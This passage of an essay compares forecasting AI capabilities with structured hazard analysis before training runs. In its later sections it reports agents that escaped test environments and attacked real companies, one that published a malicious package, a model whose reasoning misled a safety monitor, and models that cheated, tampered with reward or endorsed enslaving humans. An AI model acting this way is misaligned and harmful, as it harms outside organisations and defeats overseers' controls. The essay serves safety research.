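Forecasters have to record their prediction before they see the result because they make many minor choices, such as which small models to leave out of a fit and which formula to use. Once they know the result, they can easily favor the choices that would have predicted it. They also have to record their prompts in advance, since they could otherwise try ten and report the one that came closest to the forecast.

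The choice of scoring rule can change the conclusion. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026), which tests language models as forecasters, reports that more capable models scored better under one standard rule and worse under another on the same outputs. Someone who chose the rule after seeing the results could have reported either trend.

### The GPT-4 forecasts

The best-known example is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI fitted a scaling law to the losses of models trained with at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute. Shortly after GPT-4's training run began, and without using any results from it, OpenAI used the law to predict GPT-4's final loss on the company's own code. The prediction was very accurate.

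OpenAI also predicted an ability, using models with at most 1/1,000 of the compute. HumanEval is a set of short Python problems, and the pass rate on a problem is the share of attempts that solve it. The team found that

−E[ln(pass rate)] = αC^(−k)

where E is the average over problems, C is training compute, and α and k are fitted constants. It set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and registered its predictions before training ended, using only information from before training began. The published graph covers the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very close. OpenAI reports that the other groups came out almost as well, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

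To see how such a forecast works, suppose the left side of the formula is 2.0, 1.4 and 0.98 for three small models, each trained with ten times the compute of the one before. Every tenfold step multiplies the value by 0.7, so k is about 0.155. Two steps later the value should be

0.98 × 0.7² ≈ 0.48

and the pass rate should be e^(−0.48), or about 62%. The three small models had pass rates of about 14%, 25% and 38%. If the third value had been 1.03 instead of 0.98, a line refitted to all three points would have given 59%, so a small error in one small model shifts the forecast by three points.

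The 62% is a geometric mean, so the ordinary average will be higher if some problems are harder than others. Pass rates of 90% and 42.5% on two problems, for example, have a geometric mean of 62% but average 66%. The formula also can't be used if a model never solves a problem, because the logarithm of zero is infinite, so OpenAI used only problems that every model in the fit had solved at least once in many attempts. The method therefore can't forecast an ability that none of the small models shows.

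OpenAI gave an example of a trend that would have misled forecasters. In a task called Hindsight Neglect, a model must judge whether a bet was sensible when it was made, regardless of the outcome. Larger models had been doing worse on the task, so extending the trend would have predicted a further decline, but GPT-4 did better.

This is impressive evidence that some abilities are predictable over a thousandfold increase in compute, but OpenAI chose which graph to publish, kept its recorded predictions private until the model was finished, and did not disclose the model's size or compute. It said it planned to register predictions for various capabilities before future large training runs, and hoped this would become a common goal in the field.

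### From compute to a benchmark score

Laboratories often forecast benchmark scores in two stages. They first use compute to predict the task loss, which measures how much probability a model will give to the correct answers. They then convert task loss into accuracy with a second curve, fitted to existing models. Meta used this method for Llama 3.

Errors in the first stage can grow in the second. Suppose that on a test with four options per question, accuracy depends on task loss L as

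accuracy = 0.25 + 0.75 / (1 + e^(10(L − 1)))

If the team predicts a task loss of 1.00, it will forecast an accuracy of 62.5%. If the task loss turns out to be 5% higher, at 1.05, the accuracy will be only 53.3%, about nine percentage points below the forecast.

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, therefore fitted accuracy directly to compute. They work at Apple, and their 130 experiments included models with up to 17 billion parameters. Their formula is

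−ln Q = A / C^α

where Q is accuracy and A and α are fitted constants. For multiple-choice tests they first subtract the effect of guessing, so that a score of 40% with four options counts as (0.40 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.20. This is close to OpenAI's formula, but it takes the logarithm of an average instead of the average of logarithms.

They fitted the constants to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and then predicted the scores of models with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The direct forecasts had an average relative error of 2.0%, compared with 6.4% and 6.7% for two versions of the two-stage method. In another comparison, with twelve benchmarks, the direct method's average error was 4.7%, but its error was 9.7% on the word problems of GSM8K and 13.4% on a programming test, so it was less accurate on the harder tests of reasoning. The 6.7-fold extrapolation is also much smaller than the thousandfold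 one for GPT-4.

Forecasts made without any small training runs are much worse. In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) gave forecasters a written description of a benchmark and asked what GPT-4 or GPT-4o had scored on it, from 0 to 100. GPT-5 was off by about 15 points on average, compared with 21 to 23 points for always guessing the average score. In a small pilot, seven doctoral students were off by 19.6 points on a set where guessing the average was off by 21.7. GPT-5 was better at telling which of two parts of a benchmark would be harder, which would be enough to decide what to test first. The tasks were far more varied than Krajewski's, so the errors aren't strictly comparable, but the difference gives some idea of what a team gains from training a series of small models.

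### Why these forecasts fail

Lourie and colleagues found that only a minority of scaling laws for benchmark scores extrapolate reliably, a result cited in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026).

One cause is that a small model's score may be no better than guessing, which leaves no trend to fit. Krajewski and colleagues left out results within five percentage points of chance, and found that their forecasts became reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which differed between tasks. Researchers can partly get around this by training small models further on examples of a task, which makes the ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the mechanisms inside models, describes a law that Snell and colleagues built on this effect. It predicts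 whether an ability will have appeared in ordinary models with up to four times the compute of the small ones.

Some sudden jumps in ability come from how the model is scored. Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a problem right. If its accuracy on each step rises from 80% to 90% to 95%, the share of problems it solves rises from 11% to 35% to 60%. A forecaster who looks only at final answers will see a sudden jump, even though accuracy on single steps improved steadily. Krajewski and colleagues note that other jumps may be real changes in the model.

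Multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast for a different reason. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces the difficulty to the probability that models give to wrong answers. A smaller model might give the correct answer a probability of 30% and one wrong answer 25%, while a larger model gives them 35% and 40%. The larger model would then miss a question that the smaller one got right, even though it gives the correct answer a higher probability. To forecast the score, a team also has to predict the probabilities of the wrong answers.

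A forecast is also of little use unless it states how many attempts the model gets at each problem. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) fitted a version of OpenAI's formula to the chance that a model solves a problem at least once in k attempts. As k increased, the exponent on compute rose from 0.121 to 0.375. With the lower exponent, ten times the compute removes about 24% of the error that compute can remove, and with the higher one it removes about 58%.

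A change in training data can also make a fit unreliable. In *Capability Salience Vector*, Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025) trained two series of models with the same architecture on different mixtures of the same sources. At equal compute, the two series scored differently on tests of common sense and reasoning. Average loss didn't reliably predict the scores either, but Ge and colleagues predicted them better when they gave extra weight to the tokens that mattered most for each ability.

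Post-training, the further training that turns a raw language model into a product, changes some scores much more than others. Zhang and colleagues therefore estimated how good a model of a given size can become after post-training. They fitted a curve that 98% of models should fall below, using about 5,000 existing evaluations and 2,000 new ones. At 10²⁴ FLOP, a little under twice Chinchilla's compute, the curve gives 83% on a test of following instructions and 54% on hard mathematics problems.

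Zhang and colleagues then checked whether curves fitted to older models still held for newer ones. On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. Across all six, the average error was 2.2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute. In mathematics, the limit kept rising because developers found better ways to train models of the same size. The curves are useful for setting a budget, but this was an easier test than OpenAI's because it checked them only at amounts of compute that the older models had already covered.

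### Forecasts during a run

Some of the best recent results come from forecasts made after training has started. These forecasts are too late to help a laboratory decide whether to begin a run, but it can use them to decide whether to stop the run or to prepare for the model it will produce.

Patel and colleagues gave a model solutions written by stronger models and measured how well it predicted them, for instance how often the actual next token was among its top five predictions. A model may be able to predict much of a good solution before it can solve the problem itself. They used early versions of one seven-billion-parameter model to predict its final accuracy on ten benchmarks, after about 18 times as much training. Their typical error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for forecasts from loss and 5.5 for forecasts from compute. The new measures were the most accurate on only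 five of the ten benchmarks, but their largest error was about seven points, while the other methods' largest was 13.

Small models can help researchers choose training data before a large run. Patel and colleagues used very small models to rank 25 sets of training data. Their ranking matched the one from billion-parameter models on more than 85% of pairs and took about 1/100,000 of the compute.

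The largest test is TEA LEAVES, a benchmark built from 682 real training runs, which Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, published in November. A forecaster sees the first 20% of a run, with its settings, a description and parts of the code, and predicts the rest. Its skill is

skill = 1 − (forecaster's error / error from repeating the last value)

If repeating the last value would be off by 0.5 on average, a forecaster with a skill of 0.66 would be off by about 0.17.

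Claude Opus 5 had a forecasting skill of 0.70 on loss curves from pretraining, compared with 0.66 for the best curve-extending program, which uses no information about the experiment. Loss curves are so smooth that understanding the experiment adds little. On the noisy reward curves of reinforcement learning, Opus 5 scored 0.43 and the best program scored 0.13. A third of that lead came from giving Opus 5 the experiment's description and code. Its skill fell to 0.31 on runs that individual users had uploaded with sparse records.

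No method reliably identified runs that were about to fail. Zhao and colleagues mixed 100 failed runs with 200 healthy ones. Shortly before a failure, with 2% of the training budget to go, the best language models rated a failing run as more likely to fail than a healthy one about three times in four, compared with one in two for guessing. When the researchers allowed one false alarm for every five healthy runs, the best general method caught 41% of failures. A simple threshold on one quantity did better, but the researchers had used that quantity to label 38 of the failures. If 5% of a laboratory's runs fail, the general method would raise about ten alarms for each failure it caught.

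One experiment tested something closer to mechanistic prediction. Zhao and colleagues trained 72 small models and froze the embedding table partway through training in half of them. Forecasters saw only the part of each run before the freeze. Given a description of the change, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol correctly picked the better run in all 36 pairs, while choosing whichever run was ahead when the visible part ended was right 46% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol predicted that freezing would raise the loss by 0.098, and it rose by 0.116. The two forecasters may have been recalling similar experiments, which they could not do for a design that nobody has tried. Zhao and colleagues think that forecasting an untried design will require understanding the mechanism.

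### Predicting when an ability will appear

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, based the forecast on a known mechanism and used the strictest pre-registration of any of these tests. Howe worked alone with one gaming graphics card and very small models. The ability being forecast was induction, in which a model that has seen A followed by B predicts B when it sees A again. Earlier research had found that models first develop a component that looks back at the previous token, and that induction depends on this component.

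Howe trained 30 models that differed only in their random starting points. Induction appeared suddenly, between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The earlier component always appeared first, typically 975 steps ahead, and the order in which the models formed it almost perfectly matched the order in which they learned induction. The loss curve predicted that order equally well but gave only about 50 steps of warning, when the change was already under way.

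Before training any new models, Howe then published a fixed rule predicting that induction would appear between 825 and 1,125 steps after the component. It appeared within that interval in all ten wider models and in nine of ten models trained on a different artificial language.

Howe also tested the rule in conditions meant to break it, and it failed in two of them. In a language where looking back at the previous token was useful for reasons other than induction, the component formed in all ten models that couldn't learn induction, so the rule wrongly predicted induction in each of them. Adding a second signal, from the models' behaviour, fixed this. The rule also failed when Howe halved the learning rate, which more than doubled the delay between the component forming and induction appearing. Howe therefore replaced the fixed number of steps with a ratio, predicting that induction would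 appear at 1.11 to 1.36 times the step at which the component forms. This was right in all five runs of a final test, though a rule that was right only 60% of the time would also get all five right about one time in thirteen.

The discipline is worth copying, but the method won't transfer easily to large models. Nobody knows the precursors of most abilities that worry people. Howe could measure false alarms only by deliberately training models that lacked the ability, and a laboratory that trains one very large model has no such models for comparison.

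### Forecasting dangerous abilities

A team forecasting a model's dangers has to predict what people could do with it, including people who try hard to get around its safeguards, whereas a forecast of a benchmark score covers how the model will answer a fixed set of questions.

Even a perfect forecast of two models' chemistry knowledge can miss a difference in how often they comply with dangerous requests. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) found that OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both answered between 70% and 75% of a set of hazardous chemistry questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with about half of dangerous requests and o1 with 10% to 15%.

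Researchers can measure danger more directly by testing how much better people perform a harmful task with a model's help, but such studies can take months. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes to estimate the answer for a new model from its scores on public benchmarks:

U = β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ

U is the extra harm that people can do with the model's help, each BM is a benchmark score, and the β values come from studies of earlier models. The best set of benchmarks might differ between biology and hacking. The proposal is sensible, but it needs many past studies. With five earlier models and five benchmarks, a formula like this could fit the past results exactly and still have no predictive value.

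Rare behaviour is also hard to forecast. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) used a sample of 44 to forecast the worst response a model would give to a large number of toxic prompts. For all eleven models, the forecasts were too low for at least some numbers of prompts. In one family, the worst forecast was too low by a factor of 55 for the smallest model and 246 for the largest, so the largest model wasn't easier to predict. The test covered only one kind of bad output, and the results may not hold for others.

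Even after training, a team may not know whether its forecast was right. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), most risk evaluations tend to underestimate the worst case. If a company predicts that its model won't be able to help with a weapon, and its testers fail to get help, the forecast will seem correct even if a more determined tester would have succeeded. An error in forecasting a programming benchmark score, by contrast, is clear as soon as the model is tested. This difference is one reason to analyse hazards as well as forecast scores.

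### What companies publish and what the rules require

Developers usually publish their results after training, in documents such as OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card*, which describes how the company trained and evaluated the model. These documents report a model's scores but seldom what its developer had expected. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) also relies on measurement. The company decides what level of ability would make misuse possible, translates that level into a score on a set of tests, and checks whether its models reach it.

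The European Union's voluntary code for developers of general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring forecasts. Its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) commits companies that sign the code to estimating when they expect to have a model that exceeds the highest level of risk their models have reached. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, has written a template for such companies with a section on "Estimated timelines to higher tiers". A company could meet the requirement by giving a wide range of years. It doesn't have to name a task, fix the prompting and tools, or choose a scoring rule for a particular training run.

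California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and a report before they release a new model. Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law?* explains that the report must summarise the model's capabilities and the results of risk assessments. The developer can write all of this after training. The California Legislature's *SB 53*, an analysis of the bill, does not list forecasts among the duties. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar main duties, requiring large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours.

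Companies have understandable reasons to keep forecasts private. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size and compute for competitive and safety reasons, and a forecast can reveal the same information. In the earlier example, a rival who knew the fitted line and saw a forecast of 62% could work out that the company planned to use 100 times the compute of its largest test model. Forecasts of dangerous abilities may also reveal how to elicit them, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) warns that such methods could be too sensitive to share. California lets companies redact their frameworks to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. A company might also fear lawsuits if it predicts that a model will be dangerous and trains it anyway.

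Most of these reasons are against publishing a forecast early, but a company could still register one without publishing it. It could give the forecast to a regulator, or publish a cryptographic fingerprint of it, a short code that changes if anyone alters a word. When the company later released the text, outsiders could check that it was the original. The company would have to announce how many forecasts it had registered. Otherwise, it could register twenty and reveal only the ones that came true. Outsiders would learn nothing from a fingerprint until after the run, so if people need a warning before training starts, someone outside the company has to be able to read the forecast.

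## Analysing hazards before an experiment is run

Unlike a capability forecast, a hazard analysis starts with the harms people want to prevent and works back to how a run could cause them. Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and car manufacturing do this routinely, and researchers have tried two of their methods on machine learning.

### Broken parts and lost control

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) goes back to military projects of the 1940s. As Rismani, Shelby and colleagues explain in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), a team lists the parts of a system, or the steps of a process, and asks how each could fail, what would happen, why, and whether anyone would notice. The team then gives each failure three scores from 1 to 10 and multiplies them:

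risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

Failures that are harder to notice get a higher detection score, so that the product rises with the risk. Suppose a team trains an agent on a closed network. A firewall that lets traffic out might score 9 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 8 for detection, giving 9 × 2 × 8 = 144. A crashed chip might score 3 × 8 × 1 = 24, so the team deals with the firewall first. The formula is crude, since a disaster that almost never happens (10 × 1 × 5) gets the same score as a nuisance that happens fairly often (2 × 5 × 5).

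FMEA also tends to miss accidents in which no part fails. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander. Engineers knew that sensors in the lander's legs would produce a false signal when the legs unfolded, but the software requirements didn't include this. The software therefore registered the signal as a landing and switched off the engines 40 metres above the ground.

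System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), the method the handbook teaches, treats an accident as a loss of control, which may or may not involve a broken part. It has four steps:

1. The analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. A hazard in STPA is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions outside the system are bad enough.
2. They draw a diagram of who or what controls what, and what feedback each controller gets.
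3. They ask when each command in the diagram would be unsafe. It may be missing, wrong for the situation, badly timed, or in force for too long or too short a time.
4. They look for the causes of each unsafe command and write requirements to prevent them.

STPA assumes the worst case instead of estimating how likely a hazard is. The handbook describes an aircraft battery whose manufacturer had calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours. In 2013 two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks. Assuming the worst case avoids such mistakes, but a team can then rank its findings only by how bad the loss would be. Leveson and Thomas report that STPA found everything the older methods found and more, at lower cost. They developed the method, so independent comparisons would be more convincing.

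### An agent on a network

Suppose a laboratory wants to train an agent to find security weaknesses. The agent practises on a simulated network built by a contractor and earns a reward for each simulated machine it breaks into. The laboratory wants to prevent three losses: harm to people outside the exercise, disclosure of private information, and damage to its own systems.

One hazard is that the agent can reach systems outside the exercise. This counts as a hazard even if the agent never uses the connection. The analysts want to rule out that access itself, so they don't have to predict what the agent will do.

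A manager controls whether the run starts, and relies on the contractor's report that the network is closed. An engineer can stop the run, and relies on logs and on the agent's written record of its work. The agent controls the simulated machines, and relies on their replies and on its instructions. The next step gives a table like this one:

| Command | Missing | Wrong for the situation | Badly timed | Wrong duration |
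|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager approves the run | No hazard, only delay | The network is open to the outside | Approval comes before anyone has tested the network | Approval stays in force after the contractor changes the network |
| Engineer stops the run | The agent has reached a real system | No hazard, only a wasted run | The stop comes after the agent has copied private data | The run restarts before anyone has closed the connection |
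| Agent attacks a machine | No hazard | The machine belongs to a real company | The attack comes before the agent has checked that the machine is in the exercise | The attack continues after signs that the machine is real |

The analysts then look for reasons a manager might approve an open network. The contractor might have thought the laboratory would close it, or the last test might have covered an older version. To guard against both, someone must try to reach an outside address from inside the network before every run, and the run can't start until the attempt fails.

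The agent could attack a real company because its instructions describe everything it can see as simulated. The laboratory can reduce this risk by telling the agent which machines it may attack instead of describing the network. The engineer might stop the run too late because the agent's record makes the attack look harmless, so the engineer also needs logs that the agent doesn't write.

None of this requires a theory of how neural networks learn, or any compute. But the example looks easier now than it would have been before the summer of 2026, when laboratories disclosed very similar accidents.

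### What practitioners and researchers found

In the summer of 2022, Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 people from six companies who assessed the social and ethical risks of machine learning as part of their work. The interviewer took about five minutes each to explain failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), using the example of a car tyre, and system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), using the example of a surgical technique. The interviewees were then asked how they would apply each method to a system they had assessed.

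The interviewees liked the structure both methods offered but expected trouble using them. One product manager said the methods were "so far from where our engineering culture is at" that companies would have to hire a new type of person. Others said companies judge product teams on launches and research teams on papers, so a review that delays either one is unwelcome. A researcher said it is very hard to get people to write down a model of an entire machine learning system, as STPA's second step requires. Another said nobody could tell whether a future harm was 10% or 90% likely.

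The participants gave only first impressions, and just two of the 30 were engineers. The study also recruited people who already worked on risk, so it probably understates how much resistance the methods would meet.

The methods need some changes. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, argue that older hazard methods suit systems with explicitly programmed goals that don't learn or gain new abilities. They consider STPA a better fit, but their version doesn't try to address alignment or whether anyone should train a more capable system. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, applied STPA to a program that warns of sepsis in premature babies, an insulin pump that learns its doses, and image generators. They could follow all of its steps, but had to adapt them to models with opaque workings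 and uncertain abilities.

STPA is easiest to apply to an agent with one narrow job. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that resolves calendar clashes. A user books an appointment to treat a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and reveals the reason in an email to a colleague, even though every tool works as designed and no attacker is involved.

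Doshi and colleagues start from the loss of privacy and derive the rule that an email must not contain information that should be kept private from its recipient. They want a separate program to check each email against this rule before it is sent, so that safety doesn't depend on the model's judgement. They then used software to search every sequence of actions up to a fixed length in a simplified version of the system. The search found leaks when the rules were absent, but none when they were applied. The guarantee holds only if someone has correctly labelled the private data, and Doshi and colleagues doubt that anyone could write such precise rules for a general-purpose agent.

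Google has published the most useful evidence on how much work STPA takes, though for ordinary software. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) cites a Google pilot in which two engineers worked part-time for five months. They found defects that Google could have caught by doing the analysis at the start, which would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

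In an article for USENIX, an association of computer systems specialists, Google engineers apply STPA to an outage from 2021. A program cut the computing allowance of any service that seemed to be using less than its share, and it received a usage figure for one critical service that was far too low. Google had built in a delay of several weeks so that someone could object to a cut, but nobody had set up a notification. When the delay ended, the cut took effect and caused the outage. Engineers had put much more work into the program's decisions than into the information it received.

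Such a flaw is easier to find after an outage than before one. But the engineers also report that other analyses took only weeks each and uncovered hundreds of scenarios that hadn't yet caused an outage. In the talk *Mapping a Better Future with STPA*, Klein (2025), another Google engineer, credits the method with preventing major incidents, though outsiders can't easily check this because the incidents didn't happen.

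Language models could further reduce the effort of hazard analysis, but they also introduce hazards. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to an AI tool that performs STPA. The hazards it lists include a tampered system description that steers the analysis and a report emailed before its errors are resolved.

There is little sign that AI companies use these methods on their most capable models. In 2024 *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* could not establish whether anyone had used FMEA or STPA for machine learning in practice. Mylius found that the leading companies' safety frameworks mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but no systematic method. The companies may do more hazard analysis than they publish.

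### The case for finding out by experiment

The laboratories' own statements put more weight on testing. Anthropic's 2023 statement "Core views on AI safety" warned against reasoning from the armchair and gave the company's motto as "show, don't tell". The motto was about publishing research before opinions, but it also suits the company's view of safety. OpenAI's policy of iterative deployment similarly relies on learning from each release. An analyst can't list all the harms a model could cause while some of its abilities are unknown. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) gives this lack of knowledge about what a model can do as the reason companies test it before release.

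Emergent misalignment is the best evidence for this position. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the answers contained security flaws and didn't mention them. The model then gave disturbing answers to unrelated questions, for example that AI should enslave humans. It did so about 20% of the time on selected questions. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class, so the flawed code alone didn't cause it.

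Before publishing, the team reportedly showed other researchers a long list of possible results with the real ones mixed in. They found the real ones highly surprising. If specialists didn't expect these results even when they saw them written down, people at a review meeting would probably not have given them much attention.

An analyst could have listed "training on one bad habit may spread others" without thinking it likely, but it would have been one of hundreds of entries. STPA offers no way to tell which are probable, so it took an experiment to show that this one deserved attention.

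The experiment was also harmless, since the models only answered questions. It supports running contained experiments, which people who favour hazard analysis can accept.

Experiments have since made the effect somewhat more predictable. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity before the narrow training could predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. A laboratory could eventually use this signal to review an experiment before running it, but only because researchers had already discovered the effect by accident.

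Anthropic later tested a more specific suspicion, that a model which learns to cheat in training will misbehave more widely. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company deliberately trained a large model on 80 real training environments in which cheating was possible. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. A second language model simulated the results of all these actions, so the first could do no damage. This is close to what Rahimi and Recht asked for in 2017, an experiment designed to test an explanation.

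### The test incidents of 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face. Anthropic then searched the records of 141,006 of its own security tests and reported on 30 July that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. In August it found a fourth incident, from January.

In each test, the model had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target. The model was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional one. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed. An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's application and stopped when it realised the target was real.

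A review beforehand could clearly have caught the open internet connection. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular, the partner that ran the test environment, and neither company knew about the connection until the search in July. In the same report, Anthropic said that checking every route to the internet before the run would have helped. It later admitted that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration. It now asks its partners to check the configuration before each evaluation, confirm that the task is solvable, tell the model what it may attack, and monitor the run as it happens.

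A single attempt to reach an outside address from one of the affected environments would have revealed the open connection. Running more tests and sampling the results would have been much less reliable. The three incidents in the July report involved six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, so someone who read 1,000 of those records at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six.

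A review would have had more trouble anticipating the models' conduct. In July Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had arguably been reasonable to think the targets were simulated. It withdrew that diagnosis in September, after investigators had rerun parts of the Mythos 5 incident with stronger hints that the internet was real. The model acknowledged more often that it might do harm, but its behaviour hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had been reckless in pursuing their task.

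An STPA analyst could have foreseen part of this. Analysts using the method consider what happens when a controller is wrong about the thing it controls, so their list of hazards should include "the agent attacks a real system that it takes for a simulated one". Anthropic had also reported milder versions of both faults in earlier models. But the analyst could not have learned from a diagram that Mythos 5 would explain away such strong evidence, or how often. In a later simulation of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models.

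Experiments before release didn't reveal this either. Anthropic says that its audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe, and that it had never tested a security exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. Someone would have had to think of that situation before testing it, and hazard analysis is meant to identify such situations. So the failure isn't evidence for preferring testing to analysis, even though the missing knowledge was about behaviour.

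The same report describes a monitoring fault that an analyst might have caught. One of Anthropic's monitoring programs flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when given the model's reasoning, because the reasoning contained insistent claims that everything was simulated. It flagged about 50% when the reasoning was removed. Google's quota program had a similar weakness because a safeguard depended on information that could be wrong.

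Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. This is a strong argument for checking the network connection, but it doesn't apply to the other accidents that summer. OpenAI's models got out through a previously unknown software flaw, so a routine check would have found the environment closed. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet after the testers deliberately gave it access. Many useful agents need a network, and for them the model's conduct matters much more.

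Anthropic's new rules combine analysis with experiment. Before an evaluation, partners should have the model look for ways to escape the environment, under close supervision and preferably inside a second closed environment. To design this trial safely, someone has to analyse what could go wrong, and the trial may expose flaws that the analyst missed.

### Why there is so little prior review

Critics can blame the bitter lesson for this gap only if laboratories would have done more hazard analysis without it, and there is little historical evidence that they would have. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon describe the AI community as slow to adopt safety engineering, so Sutton's essay had no established practice to displace. Steamboat owners also neglected to analyse hazards beforehand, long before the essay was written.

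Deadlines and competition are better-supported explanations. The interviewees in 2022 described pressure to launch, and Anthropic described something similar in 2026. By that spring it was producing training environments faster than it could vet them. In April it froze changes to them for about a month. Once changes had stopped, it did the analysis, flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems, and required every repaired one to pass a new review. However, the people who ordered the freeze must already have thought that review was worthwhile, so lack of time may not have been the only obstacle.

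Anthropic also warns of a race to the bottom and supports a verifiable agreement to slow the whole industry. Companies may well feel competitive pressure, but they also have an interest in blaming it for their own omissions.

A lack of regulation is another plausible cause. Rismani and colleagues note that regulation accompanied the adoption of safety engineering in medical devices and cars. Without regulation, a company has most reason to analyse accidents that hurt it directly, such as outages. This could explain why Google's reliability engineers use STPA.

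Google is also a useful comparison because it competes in AI and has learned the lessons of scale as thoroughly as any company. Yet its reliability engineers decided that learning from past failures wasn't enough and adopted a method for anticipating new ones. So a company can believe in scaling and still analyse hazards in advance. We can't tell from this comparison whether the AI teams do less of this analysis because of their habits, their incentives or the difficulty of the problem, since reliability engineers differ from them in all three.

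The gap exists partly because analysis is difficult. General-purpose models have no fixed use, and nobody can yet deduce a model's behaviour from its training. But this difficulty doesn't explain why nobody had checked a network connection, since checking one requires no understanding of AI.

The best evidence that the experiment-first norm did some harm is a decision about Mythos 5. Anthropic had prepared early versions of training environments that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. It had little evidence that they would help, and weak evidence that they made the model lazy. It trained Mythos 5 both with and without them. The model trained without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but within the usual variation between runs, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic chose that model, and later called removing the environments a mistake.

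Someone who follows the experiment-first norm could easily make the same choice, because the norm favours dropping a precaution that has a measured drawback and no measured benefit. An analyst might have argued that agents will meet impossible tasks and need to learn to stop, even if the tests didn't yet show a difference. But the chosen version was also the better product, so commercial pressure explains the decision just as well. A defender of the norm could also fairly point out that better experiments later exposed the mistake.

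Internal records would help to separate these explanations. The norm would explain cases where engineers rejected a proposed review because "we'll find out when we run it", while deadline pressure would explain cases where they agreed that a review would be useful but skipped it to meet a launch date. Comparing teams with similar deadlines but different attitudes to theory would help more. A law that required structured hazard analysis would test the role of regulation, provided someone checked whether the analyses found real problems or only produced paperwork.

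Researchers could directly measure how hard it is to foresee hazards by giving analysts the plans for 50 past tests without saying which had gone wrong. The analysts would list the hazards they expected, and the researchers would count the accidents they had predicted and the false alarms. If the analysts caught most of the open connections but little of the models' unexpected behaviour, difficulty would explain only why the second kind of hazard had been missed. AI could do much of the work at little cost, but the researchers would have to use models trained before the accidents became public, since later models' training data might include reports of the accidents.
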